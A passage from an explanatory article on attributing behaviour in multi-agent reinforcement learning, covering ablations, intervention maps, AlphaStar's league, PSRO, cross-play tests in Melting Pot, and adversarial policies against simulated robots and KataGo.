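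A large population adds less evidence when its members share ancestry. If the full and ablated populations each descend from a single ancestor, comparing them is close to comparing two training runs. Several populations trained with different random seeds would give much stronger evidence than 30 related members.

Even a perfect ablation would attribute camping to a component of the training system, not to a policy. All 30 members of the full population had the two-timescale network, so the ablation cannot show why one member camped more than another or which member camped first.

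Other steps in the series change several things at once. Moving from self-play to a population gives an agent more varied partners and opponents, but it also turns on automatic hyperparameter adjustment. The rise from 9 to 14 flags could come from either change. Training a single self-play policy with the best hyperparameters from the population would help separate the two effects.

### Changing what an agent can do or observe

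Retraining without a component tests whether an agent needs it to learn a behaviour, but testing whether a trained agent relies on something requires changing it during play. DeepMind's agents hit 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans. To test whether this accuracy explained their wins, DeepMind discarded some of the agents' successful tags without retraining them. At 40% accuracy, the agents still beat a team of medium-skill bots 90% of the time, down from 100% at full accuracy. Accurate tagging therefore contributed to winning but was far from the whole explanation.

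In their soccer study, Liu and colleagues introduced a similar intervention on a policy's observations, called counterfactual policy divergence. It changes one part of an observation, such as the teammate's position, and measures how much the action probabilities change. A large change means that the policy uses that information. The method avoids the main objection to probing because it measures an effect on actions.

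*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) applied the test throughout training. After about five hours, the ball influenced an agent's policy 40 times as much as its teammate did and 700 times as much as either opponent did. The other players' influence grew later, as the agents moved from chasing the ball to coordinated play. This measure can show whether teammates take account of each other, which the box counts in hide-and-seek could not.

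Liu and colleagues could not use the measure for policies with memory. If a researcher moves the teammate in the current observation, the observation contradicts the agent's memory of where the teammate just was, so the policy's response may reveal little about normal play. The same problem would arise with the Capture the Flag agents.

*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined several interventions to explain swarming in a simulation of predators and prey. Predators gained a point for touching prey, and the prey lost one. Moving also carried a small penalty. No agent received a reward for staying in a group, but the prey learned to gather and move in the same direction. Each agent observed the positions and orientations of up to six nearby prey and six nearby predators, and controlled its turning and forward acceleration.

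The researchers first ranked the observed features with SHAP, which applies Shapley values to features instead of agents and estimates how much each contributes to the policy's output. The nearest predator's position influenced the prey's turning most, while no feature had much influence on acceleration.

The ranking scores the predator's horizontal and vertical positions differently, although the arena has no preferred direction. Mi and colleagues suggest that a directional bias in the recorded data caused the difference. SHAP scores therefore depend on the situations in the sample as well as on the policy.

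They then retrained the policies with some features hidden and tested them on 20 random seeds. The prey still aligned and moved as a group without their neighbours' orientations, so they did not need to copy each other's direction. Coordination disappeared when relative positions were hidden, but this result is harder to interpret because the hidden features may have included the predators' positions. If so, the prey could not locate the predators, and any coordinated escape would have failed whether or not it depended on the positions of other prey.

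In another test, the researchers fixed the acceleration of trained prey at its maximum. The prey still formed compact groups, which confirms that turning is enough to produce herding.

The last tool was a virtual prey agent that could observe the others but was invisible to them. The researchers froze a moment of the simulation, placed the virtual agent at many positions, and recorded what the policy would do at each. The others would have reacted to a visible agent and changed the situation under study.

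The resulting map had a sharp line where the policy switched turning direction. This line followed the points equally close to two predators. On either side, prey turned away from the nearer predator and so towards the line. Real prey moved to the line, stayed near it, and followed it when the predators moved. Herding could arise without attraction between prey, because each one heads for the same safe place.

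Mi and colleagues also compared the trained prey with three older swarm models based on hand-written rules. On average, the trained prey stayed about half as far from the line as the prey in those models. This comparison adds little, because the older models describe how animals align and keep their distance, not how they find a line between predators. Removing the other prey from one agent's observations would be more informative. If that agent still moved to the line, attraction between prey would be unnecessary.

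The map is harder to interpret in a walled arena, where prey respond to both walls and predators. To isolate the effect of the walls, Mi and colleagues gave every prey agent a false observation that placed the nearest predator exactly at the prey's own position. The prey swirled around the arena without hitting the walls, and the researchers concluded that swirling is a way of avoiding walls. But prey rarely have a predator exactly on top of them, and a network can behave strangely on inputs that were rare in training. Moving the predators far away would be a more natural way to remove their influence, if training had included that situation.

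In a second task, where robots fill a target shape, the researchers used the virtual agent to map the output of the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The highest estimates were in the empty centre of the shape at first and moved towards the edges as the centre filled. The map of the policy's turning is more useful for attributing behaviour, because the critic does not choose actions.

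A researcher could make the same map for two checkpoints and subtract one from the other to help find situations where the two policies act differently. The method works well for the prey because their networks have no memory, so an agent's current observation determines its action probabilities. For Capture the Flag, the researcher would also have to give the virtual player a plausible history at each position, and the map could change with the history chosen.

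## StarCraft II strategies spread across a league of policies

In Capture the Flag, a tactic could pass from one member of the population to another when the training system copied network weights. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, also trained many policies together, but they influenced each other only through the games they played. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) calls this set of policies a league.

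In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and suit different strategies. A player sees only what its own units can see, so it has to scout to learn what the opponent is building. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar's final policies ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official online service.

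### Main agents and exploiters

DeepMind trained twelve policies at once: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. The system regularly saved frozen copies of their weights and added them to the pool of opponents. By the end of training, it had saved almost 900 copies.

| Learner | Opponents | When the system saves a copy | Restart from the starting weights |
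|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all frozen policies (50%), frozen main agents it can no longer beat and old main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| League exploiter | All frozen policies | When it beats every frozen policy in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after each copy |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some games against their older copies while it wins less than 20% | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |

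The league chose each frozen opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the learner's chance of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. Choosing uniformly at random would waste many games on policies that the learner already beats. Suppose a learner beats three frozen policies in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so they appear in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength. Under that rule, the same policies would appear in 18%, 50% and 32% of games.

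The 900 copies are far from independent. All copies of one race descend from the same starting weights, and a main agent's copies are successive checkpoints of one network. After each copy, a league exploiter has a three in four chance of keeping its weights, so it produces four copies on average before it restarts. Learners never copied each other, so if a main agent and an exploiter share a strategy, either both learned it in the league or at least one of them had it from the start.

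### Strategies from human replays

The researchers produced the starting weights by training a network for each race to imitate human players, first on 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, then on 16,000 wins by much stronger ones. From each game they extracted a statistic, z, which lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made and what else appeared during the game. The network can take z as an input that specifies which strategy to follow.

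Human play continued to influence the policies in the league. Each policy received a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network, and main agents sometimes received a z from a human game and extra reward for following it. Vinyals and colleagues tested these influences by adding them one at a time.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
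| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

The game's own "very easy" bot had a rating of 418, so the policy trained without human data hardly learned to play. Starting reinforcement learning from the imitation weights gained only 84 points over imitation alone, and adding the penalty gained another 380. A strategy may therefore survive in a main agent partly because the penalty discourages abandoning it, even if it is not especially useful against the league.

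These tests measured how strong the policies were, not which strategies they used. They covered only Protoss on one map, and training stopped after 10 billion steps, long enough for a main agent in the full league to add only five copies of itself. The opponents used to rate the policies had also learned from human data. A policy trained without human data might find its own strategies with much longer training, but these results don't indicate what those would be.

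To find out whether an opening came from the replays, a researcher could first check how often the imitation network plays it, then repeat both stages of training without the replays that contain it.

The z input also complicates attribution, because one set of weights can play many strategies depending on z. A main agent that builds early flying units in a training game may do so only because its z specified them. Replaying the game with a different z would test this. The problem does not arise in AlphaStar's public matches, where the policies selected strategies without z.

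### Replies to exploiters

A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, so it can learn a strategy that would lose to almost anyone else. Suppose one learns to build cannons beside the main agent's base in the first minutes. Once a copy joins the league, the main agent meets it often and learns to send a worker around its base to look for cannons. Weeks later, the main agent may still do this against a human who isn't planning to build any. The habit looks pointless in a recording of that game because the opponent that made it useful isn't playing.

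If a main agent defends against cannon attacks only after it sees a cannon, its play may look the same as that of an older checkpoint without the defence until an opponent tries the attack.

Exploiters improved the league as a whole. Main agents trained without them reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. But exploiters also make the league larger and more varied. Replacing the exploiters with extra main agents would show how much of the gain comes from having more opponents and how much from having opponents trained to find weaknesses.

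Neither comparison would link the worker's search to a particular exploiter. To test that link, a researcher could retrain from a checkpoint saved before the exploiter joined, once with its copies in the pool and once without.

Main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the main agents had become harder to exploit. The decline may instead have occurred because each main exploiter restarts from the imitation weights while the main agents keep improving. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a reimplementation of the league with less computing power, gives this explanation some support. When its exploiters had fewer training steps, they could hardly catch up with the main agent, and catching up became harder over time.

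AlphaStar's exploiters trained for much longer, and its main agents also improved against a separate set of policies trained to follow chosen human strategies. Greater robustness is therefore probably part of the explanation. Still, a winning strategy could exist even though no exploiter succeeded late in training. A longer search against one frozen policy, as researchers have tried in simulated sumo and Go, might find one.

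### Policies that beat each other in a circle

The league's play may not be attributable to any single policy, even when every policy and its training history are available. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose a league contains one policy that always plays rock, one that always plays paper, and one that always plays scissors. The table shows the row policy's payoff.

| | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Average |
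|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three policies have the same average score, so a rating cannot distinguish them, even though they never make the same throw. None is the best, because each loses to one of the others.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Let r, p and s be the probabilities that the opponent uses Rock, Paper and Scissors. Rock then earns s − p on average, Paper earns r − s, and Scissors earns p − r. If any of these is positive, that move beats the opponent's mixture on average. For example, Paper earns 0.25 per game against an opponent that uses Rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. All three are zero only when r = p = s = 1/3, which is the equilibrium.

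If the league draws a policy at random for each match, a third of its matches will feature Rock, but none of its policies plays Rock a third of the time. A single policy that chooses each throw at random would produce the same overall frequencies. A match of ten throws would distinguish the two, because the policy drawn from the league would make the same throw ten times, while the single policy would do so in only about one in 20,000 matches. However, a single policy with memory could choose a throw at random and repeat it for the whole match. Its behaviour would be identical to the league's, so telling them apart would require the match log or the weights.

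In AlphaStar's league, Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three policies in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that involved an exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone, a ratio of about 15,000 to 1. The larger number of possible trios with an exploiter explains only a small part of this gap. If a quarter of the policies were main agents, those trios would outnumber the others by about 63 to 1. Main agents mostly formed a simple order, with newer ones beating older ones.

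The league's equilibrium gave most of its weight to recent policies. One main agent, created on day 20, had some of that weight until newer ones made it obsolete five days later. A description of "AlphaStar's strategy" based on the equilibrium would therefore depend on the day. Behaviour in the public matches is easier to attribute, because DeepMind entered one main agent for each race rather than a mixture.

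Circles can also form over time within a single line of training. Hernandez and colleagues found that policies trained by several forms of self-play developed in cycles, so a late checkpoint may play more like a much earlier one than like the one just before it. In DeepMind's tests, pure self-play reached almost the same rating as a mix of self-play and frozen opponents (1,519 against 1,540), but its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mix.

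### Building and weighting a set of policies

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a general method for building a set of policies and deciding how often to use each one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, start with one random policy per player and repeat four steps:

1. Play the policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
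2. Use the table to calculate a meta-strategy, which gives each policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from the meta-strategy.
4. Add the new policy to the set.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the set starts with only Rock and the meta-strategy is always the equilibrium of the current table. The first new policy learns Paper. Paper beats Rock, so it receives all the weight, and the next policy learns Scissors. Each of the three then receives a third of the weight, and no new policy can beat this mixture on average.

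Other rules for the meta-strategy give different results. If the newest policy always gets all the weight, training returns from Scissors to Rock and repeats the cycle. If all policies get equal weight, as in fictitious play, training produces a second copy of Paper before Scissors.

PSRO is convenient for attribution because every policy is a reply to a known mixture of opponents. A researcher can repeat one round without a particular opponent and see whether the new policy still learns the same strategy. But the weights alone can be misleading. For example, Rock has a weight of zero after the first round, even though Paper was learned only as a reply to it.

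Attributing behaviour also requires knowing which policy acted. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), which applies PSRO to problem-solving rules written by language models, notes that implementations often draw one strategy from the mixture and use it for evaluation in that round. If the log contains only the mixture, it doesn't show which strategy was used.

*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) explains that the main agent in league training tries to beat everyone in the population, while PSRO trains against the policies selected by a game-theoretic calculation. According to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019), PSRO's equilibrium guarantees do not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. PSRO's payoff table also grows quickly with the number of players. With ten policies per player, it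 needs 100 entries for two players and 10,000 for four.

### Cross-play tables

PSRO's payoff table is a cross-play table, in which every policy meets every other. Such a table can help show whether a result comes from one policy or depends on the pairing. A policy that scores badly with everyone has low scores across its whole row, but if it scores badly with only some co-players, its average hides this. In rock-paper-scissors, every row and column averages zero, so the results depend entirely on the pairing.

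Lanctot and colleagues used cross-play to test whether policies had become too dependent on their training partners. They trained the same pair of agents several times with different random seeds, then paired the first agent from each run with the second agent from every run. In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. In gathering, agents collect apples, and in pathfind both earn a point when both reach their destinations. The table gives the two agents' combined reward when they learned independently.

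| Game | Trained together | Trained in separate runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

Agents from separate runs played the same game and used the same learning algorithm, so the loss in laser tag comes from what each had learned with its own partner. In the other two games, the partner made almost no difference, presumably because the agents did not need to coordinate. The totals, like the reward curves in hide-and-seek, do not show whose play was responsible.

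A faster, approximate version of PSRO reduced the loss to 5.5% on the small map and 15.0% on the largest. When Lanctot and colleagues tested its most advanced policy alone instead of the mixture of policies, the loss on the small map rose to 14.7%, which they present as evidence that the mixture matters. On the largest map, however, the single policy had a loss of 11.8%, slightly lower than the mixture's 15.0%.

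### Unfamiliar co-players in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) turned play with unfamiliar co-players into a standard set of tests. Researchers train policies in one of 21 games, then test them alongside "background" policies that were absent from training. In some of the more than 80 test scenarios, the tested policies are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar ones, while in others they are the minority and have to fit in with an established group.

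Some background policies were designed to respond to others. In the game Clean Up, players earn reward by harvesting berries, but the berries grow only if someone cleans a river. One background policy cleans only if other players are cleaning. It would appear never to clean in a recording with idle players, and to clean reliably in a recording with hard-working ones. Its weights and rules are the same in both, so neither recording alone fully describes the policy.

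Results with familiar partners often predicted results with strangers poorly. In a version of the stag hunt, where players benefit from cooperating but risk a loss if others do not, Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward and others on the group's average. With two of the learning algorithms, both kinds did similarly well in training. Among unfamiliar players, the agents trained on the group's reward scored closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. The tested policies may have behaved much as they had in training, and their co-players may have caused the change in outcome.

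Another test is to give every player the same policy, much like pairing a hide-and-seek network with a copy of itself to see whether it has specialised. In a game about keeping chemical reactions running, one algorithm's policies did well together but badly when all the players were copies of one of them. The researchers conclude that some policies had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest. Identifying those jobs would require replacing the policies one at a time and seeing which reactions stopped.

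*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) still emphasises interaction with strangers, typically mixed with familiar players. This mix makes a poor result harder to interpret, because the tested policies may have responded badly to the strangers or to each other's changed behaviour.

Training a policy with varied teammates does not always help it play with new ones. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) compared independently trained policies with policies whose teammates changed from batch to batch. In the one environment tested, changing the teammates did not significantly improve performance with new ones.

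### Many policies, few strategies

A league can contain many policies but few strategies. *PopGen* (2026) tested this by repeating an experiment five times, each time training four policies by self-play from different random seeds. In one game, two agents had to meet at any of four landmarks. In only one of the five experiments did the policies together cover all four landmarks, and in another, all four policies chose the same landmark.

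The paper presents this as evidence that self-play policies often collapse to a few conventions. But four policies choosing landmarks independently and at random would cover all four only about 9% of the time, so full coverage in one experiment out of five is no rarer than expected by chance. The results from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, are more convincing. Most pairs put onions in the pot and rarely fetched a dish or served the soup. *PopGen* also found that training checkpoints followed the same strategies as the final policies and differed only in skill.

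A strategy that appears in every independent run may not be the only good one. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained groups of eight policies on the single-player submarine game Seaquest. Policies trained independently all patrolled near the sea floor. When the training method pushed the policies in a group to behave differently from one another, the best one operated just below the surface in four of five runs and outscored every independently trained policy. The common strategy therefore depended on how the training method searched for solutions as well as on the game's rewards.

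The Seaquest policies converged without copying each other's weights, so similarity alone is weak evidence of shared descent. Tracing a strategy's origin would require the training system to record each policy's starting weights, restarts and opponents.

Some newer leagues make it easier to test the influence of opponents. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a racing policy against about 55 of its own checkpoints and 20 fixed policies from outside its lineage. Four of those 20 had learned only to drive fast laps, ignoring opponents, and the other 16 came from different stages of training with other racers. Training took about 27 hours on one graphics card, so a researcher could repeat it several times without the four fast-lap policies and see whether the learner still overtook in the same way.

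## Finding whose policy explains a defeat in sumo and Go

A win can come from a flaw in the loser's policy rather than the winner's skill, as with the main exploiters in AlphaStar's league. One way to tell these apart is to test the winner against other opponents. If it also beats other good players, skill is the likelier explanation. If it loses to players that its victim would easily beat, the explanation must involve something particular to the victim. Identifying it requires another intervention, such as changing what the victim observes or which actions it can take, and then replaying the contest.

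In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used both kinds of test on simulated robots. An adversarial policy, or adversary, is trained to make a particular opponent, the victim, play badly. It can only take ordinary actions in the game, so it affects the victim through what the victim observes and through physical contact.

### Winning without standing up

The victims were policies that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each robot observes its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's weights and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the adversary only for the result. Since the victim could not change, any rise in the adversary's win rate came from the adversary's learning.

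In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner's ordinary opponent, also trained by self-play, won 47% of games. The adversary won 86% without standing up. It lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether the runner would fall in front of any unfamiliar opponent, the researchers tried a blocker that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints. Each won less than 1% of games. The second presumably collapsed at the start, so an opponent on the ground is not enough to make the runner fall.

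In a penalty shootout, however, the same controls won 30% to 50% of games, so an adversarial goalkeeper may win some games only because the kicker often fails to score.

### Hiding the opponent from the victim

The decisive test used a "masked" runner, which had the same network as before but received fixed values typical of the start of a game in place of the opponent's position. The opponents' policies stayed the same. The table shows how often the blocker won.

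| Blocker | Runner observes the blocker | Runner's view is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Each cell rules out a different explanation:

- **Ordinary opponent, normal view (47%).** The runner wins about half of these games, so it is not simply incompetent.
- **Ordinary opponent, masked view (78%).** Masking makes the runner worse, so it does not improve its running in general. The runner must normally make good use of what it observes about its opponent.
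- **Adversary, normal view (86%).** The adversary is much more dangerous to this runner than the ordinary blocker, so the runner's usual failure rate cannot explain the defeats.
- **Adversary, masked view (1%).** The adversary cannot be winning by physically blocking the way, because hiding an obstacle would not help the runner get past it.

Masking lowers the runner's win rate by 31 percentage points against the ordinary blocker and raises it by 85 against the adversary. The defeats therefore depend on how the runner's policy responds to the adversary's body position. The flaw is in the runner's policy, but it causes a defeat only if an opponent produces the observations that trigger it.

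The adversary also observes the runner, so it may respond differently when masking changes how the runner moves. Replaying the adversary's recorded movements against both versions of the runner would remove this difference. The test also covers only one runner policy. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games, but it is clearest in You Shall Not Pass.

The sumo results are harder to interpret. A humanoid wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did. Kneeling may simply be a good stance, so some of these wins may reflect a limited kind of skill.

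A defeat can also depend on the rules. In the original version of sumo, a match was a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss for the fallen wrestler, to allow attacks without contact. Counting how many victims fell untouched would show how many of the adversary's wins depend on this change.

### Unusual activity in the victim's network

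The researchers also looked for signs of the attack in the victims' networks by recording the activity of 128 units during play. They fitted a statistical model to the activity from games against one ordinary opponent, then used it to estimate how probable the activity from other games was. Activity during games against adversaries was the least probable, which suggests that the adversaries pushed the victims into unfamiliar internal states.

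Unfamiliar activity cannot be the whole explanation, though. Opponents that moved at random produced activity that was only slightly more probable, yet they almost never won at sumo or You Shall Not Pass. In humanoid sumo, even other ordinary opponents produced activity as improbable as the random ones did. Falling may also cause some of the unusual activity, since a robot on the ground observes its own body in strange positions. Comparing only the moments before a fall would help separate cause from effect.

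Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what they observe. Adversaries did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots, where the opponent's joint positions take up 15 numbers, than between humanoids, where they take up 24. But a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over, which could explain the difference. Hiding some of the humanoid opponent's joint positions from the victim would test the idea without changing the victim's body.

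Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%. New adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the original had, but they used a different method, lying on the ground so that the runner tripped over them. Masking would presumably not protect a runner from tripping, so two adversaries with similar win rates can need different explanations.

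### A disputed win at Go

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, which might explain why they were easy to exploit. Wang et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, attacked a much stronger player, the open-source Go program KataGo. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points, and try to control more of the board. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

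KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses the network to examine possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in visits per move. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, trained only on its own moves from those games, and used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

The adversary took a corner of the board and scattered weak stones over the rest, which KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, apparently predicting a win. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The automatic scoring gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained enemy stones, so the adversary won with the points from its corner.

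Human Go players scoring this game would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting, which would make KataGo the winner. In a LessWrong thread titled *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, commenters objected that the attack exploited a technicality and that KataGo was playing as its human users would want. The researchers grant on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that KataGo was in a way right to expect a win, because it could easily have captured most of the stones.

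Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was set to use. The network receives the scoring rules as an input, and the researchers had switched off the options that make KataGo pass more like a human. A commenter on LessWrong answered that KataGo, though it trained under these rules, may rarely have met positions where they matter.

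The reply shows that KataGo made a mistake under the rules of the match. The objection still limits what can be concluded from the mistake, because KataGo had correctly judged which stones would survive if play continued. More search also largely prevented the mistake, since the search then covered what would happen if both players passed.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether passing caused the defeats. In 250 games without search, KataGo passed in 247 and lost all of them, and it won the three in which it did not pass. They then altered KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no moves left outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against this version.

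### Rings that KataGo misjudges

The researchers next trained an adversary against the altered KataGo, and it learned what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures the ring. A captured group comes off the board under any rules, so the attack does not depend on how the game is scored and the earlier objection does not apply.

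The ban on passing might itself have caused these defeats. In a separate run, an adversary learned to create positions where any move except passing was a blunder. It beat the altered KataGo but lost to the normal one. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the cyclic adversary against the normal version too, with these results:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
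| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Search reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it, perhaps because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, since each covers only 50 games.

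The adversary is a poor Go player. KataGo beats the best professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and human amateurs beat the adversary. Because these results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, general skill is a very unlikely explanation for the adversary's wins.

Strange play alone does not explain KataGo's defeats. Simple programs that placed stones at random, along the edges, in a spiral or as a mirror image of their opponent's moves had almost no success against the version of KataGo that could not pass early. The cyclic adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points, the sizes on which it built rings.

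KataGo's win estimates help to locate the error. For most of a lost game, it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture. It had evaluated the ring as safe, so it was not taking a known risk.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of this judgement by comparing the network's activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (groups of units that detect the same pattern across the board) differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. Like the probes in Capture the Flag, this comparison doesn't show whether the difference affects play. One could test that by copying the channels' activity from the position with the broken ring into the other and seeing whether KataGo then defends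 the group.

### Transfer to other programs

If the weakness belonged only to KataGo's weights, the attack should fail against programs trained separately. The researchers tried the same adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

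Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to win. These games show that a person can carry out the attack. His win against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits is better evidence that it works on programs other than KataGo. Other players later used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

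Transfer between programs with different weights suggests a shared cause, because an attack tuned to one network's quirks tends to work less well on another. Wang and colleagues found this even within KataGo's own training, where adversaries did better against the checkpoint they had trained on than against an earlier or later one. Different programs misjudged the same general kind of position when Pelrine set it up in new games, so he was not just repeating an exact sequence of moves that happened to confuse KataGo.

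Other exploits of Go programs may have different causes. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that beat a copy of DeepMind's self-play program AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 visits. In a comment on the post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, one of the researchers behind the KataGo attack said this was probably a different weakness, because the published example did not look like the capture of a large ring.

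### Narrowing down the shared cause

The programs all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and learned by self-play in broadly the same way. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned to count liberties locally, passing information from stone to stone. On a closed ring, this method might count the same liberties more than once and make the group look safer than it is. Important ring-shaped groups are rare in ordinary games, so training would seldom have corrected the error. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right.

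In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested one part of this explanation, the type of network. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. The program learned only from its own games, so it could not have copied the weakness from a convolutional network. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

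Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. An adversary trained against that program won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional network, although the convolutional network might still contribute to it in KataGo. A transformer could learn a similar local method of counting if that method works in nearly all its training games. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

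They consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself may never learn to attack rings, so it would get little practice defending them. However, they reached this explanation by elimination and do not rule out a more general limitation of deep learning. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research institute FAR.AI, also lists the strategic dynamics of Go as a possible cause. The difficulty of the game can't be the whole explanation, because amateurs easily learn to defend these rings. A more direct test would be to train the same network once by self-play and once in a league with exploiters, then attack each version with the same amount of computing time.

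### Retraining against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won only about 6% of games against the latest network playing without search. KataGo could have learned to judge rings in general, or only to handle the rings this adversary built. Training new adversaries can distinguish between these explanations. The table gives the new adversaries' results against several defended programs, including one that went through nine rounds of attack and defence.

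| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Long ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |

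The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and faced different amounts of search. Most of the attacks still involve a ring, so the defended networks had not learned a general way to judge ring-shaped groups. The variations are minor to a human player and about equally easy to defend against.

The gift attack exposes a separate flaw. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, predicting that it can take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's network trained with this rule and receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Someone who hadn't looked at the games might have counted these defeats as further evidence of the problem with rings.

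In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after training with about a quarter of the computing time used to train its victim. Another adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more.

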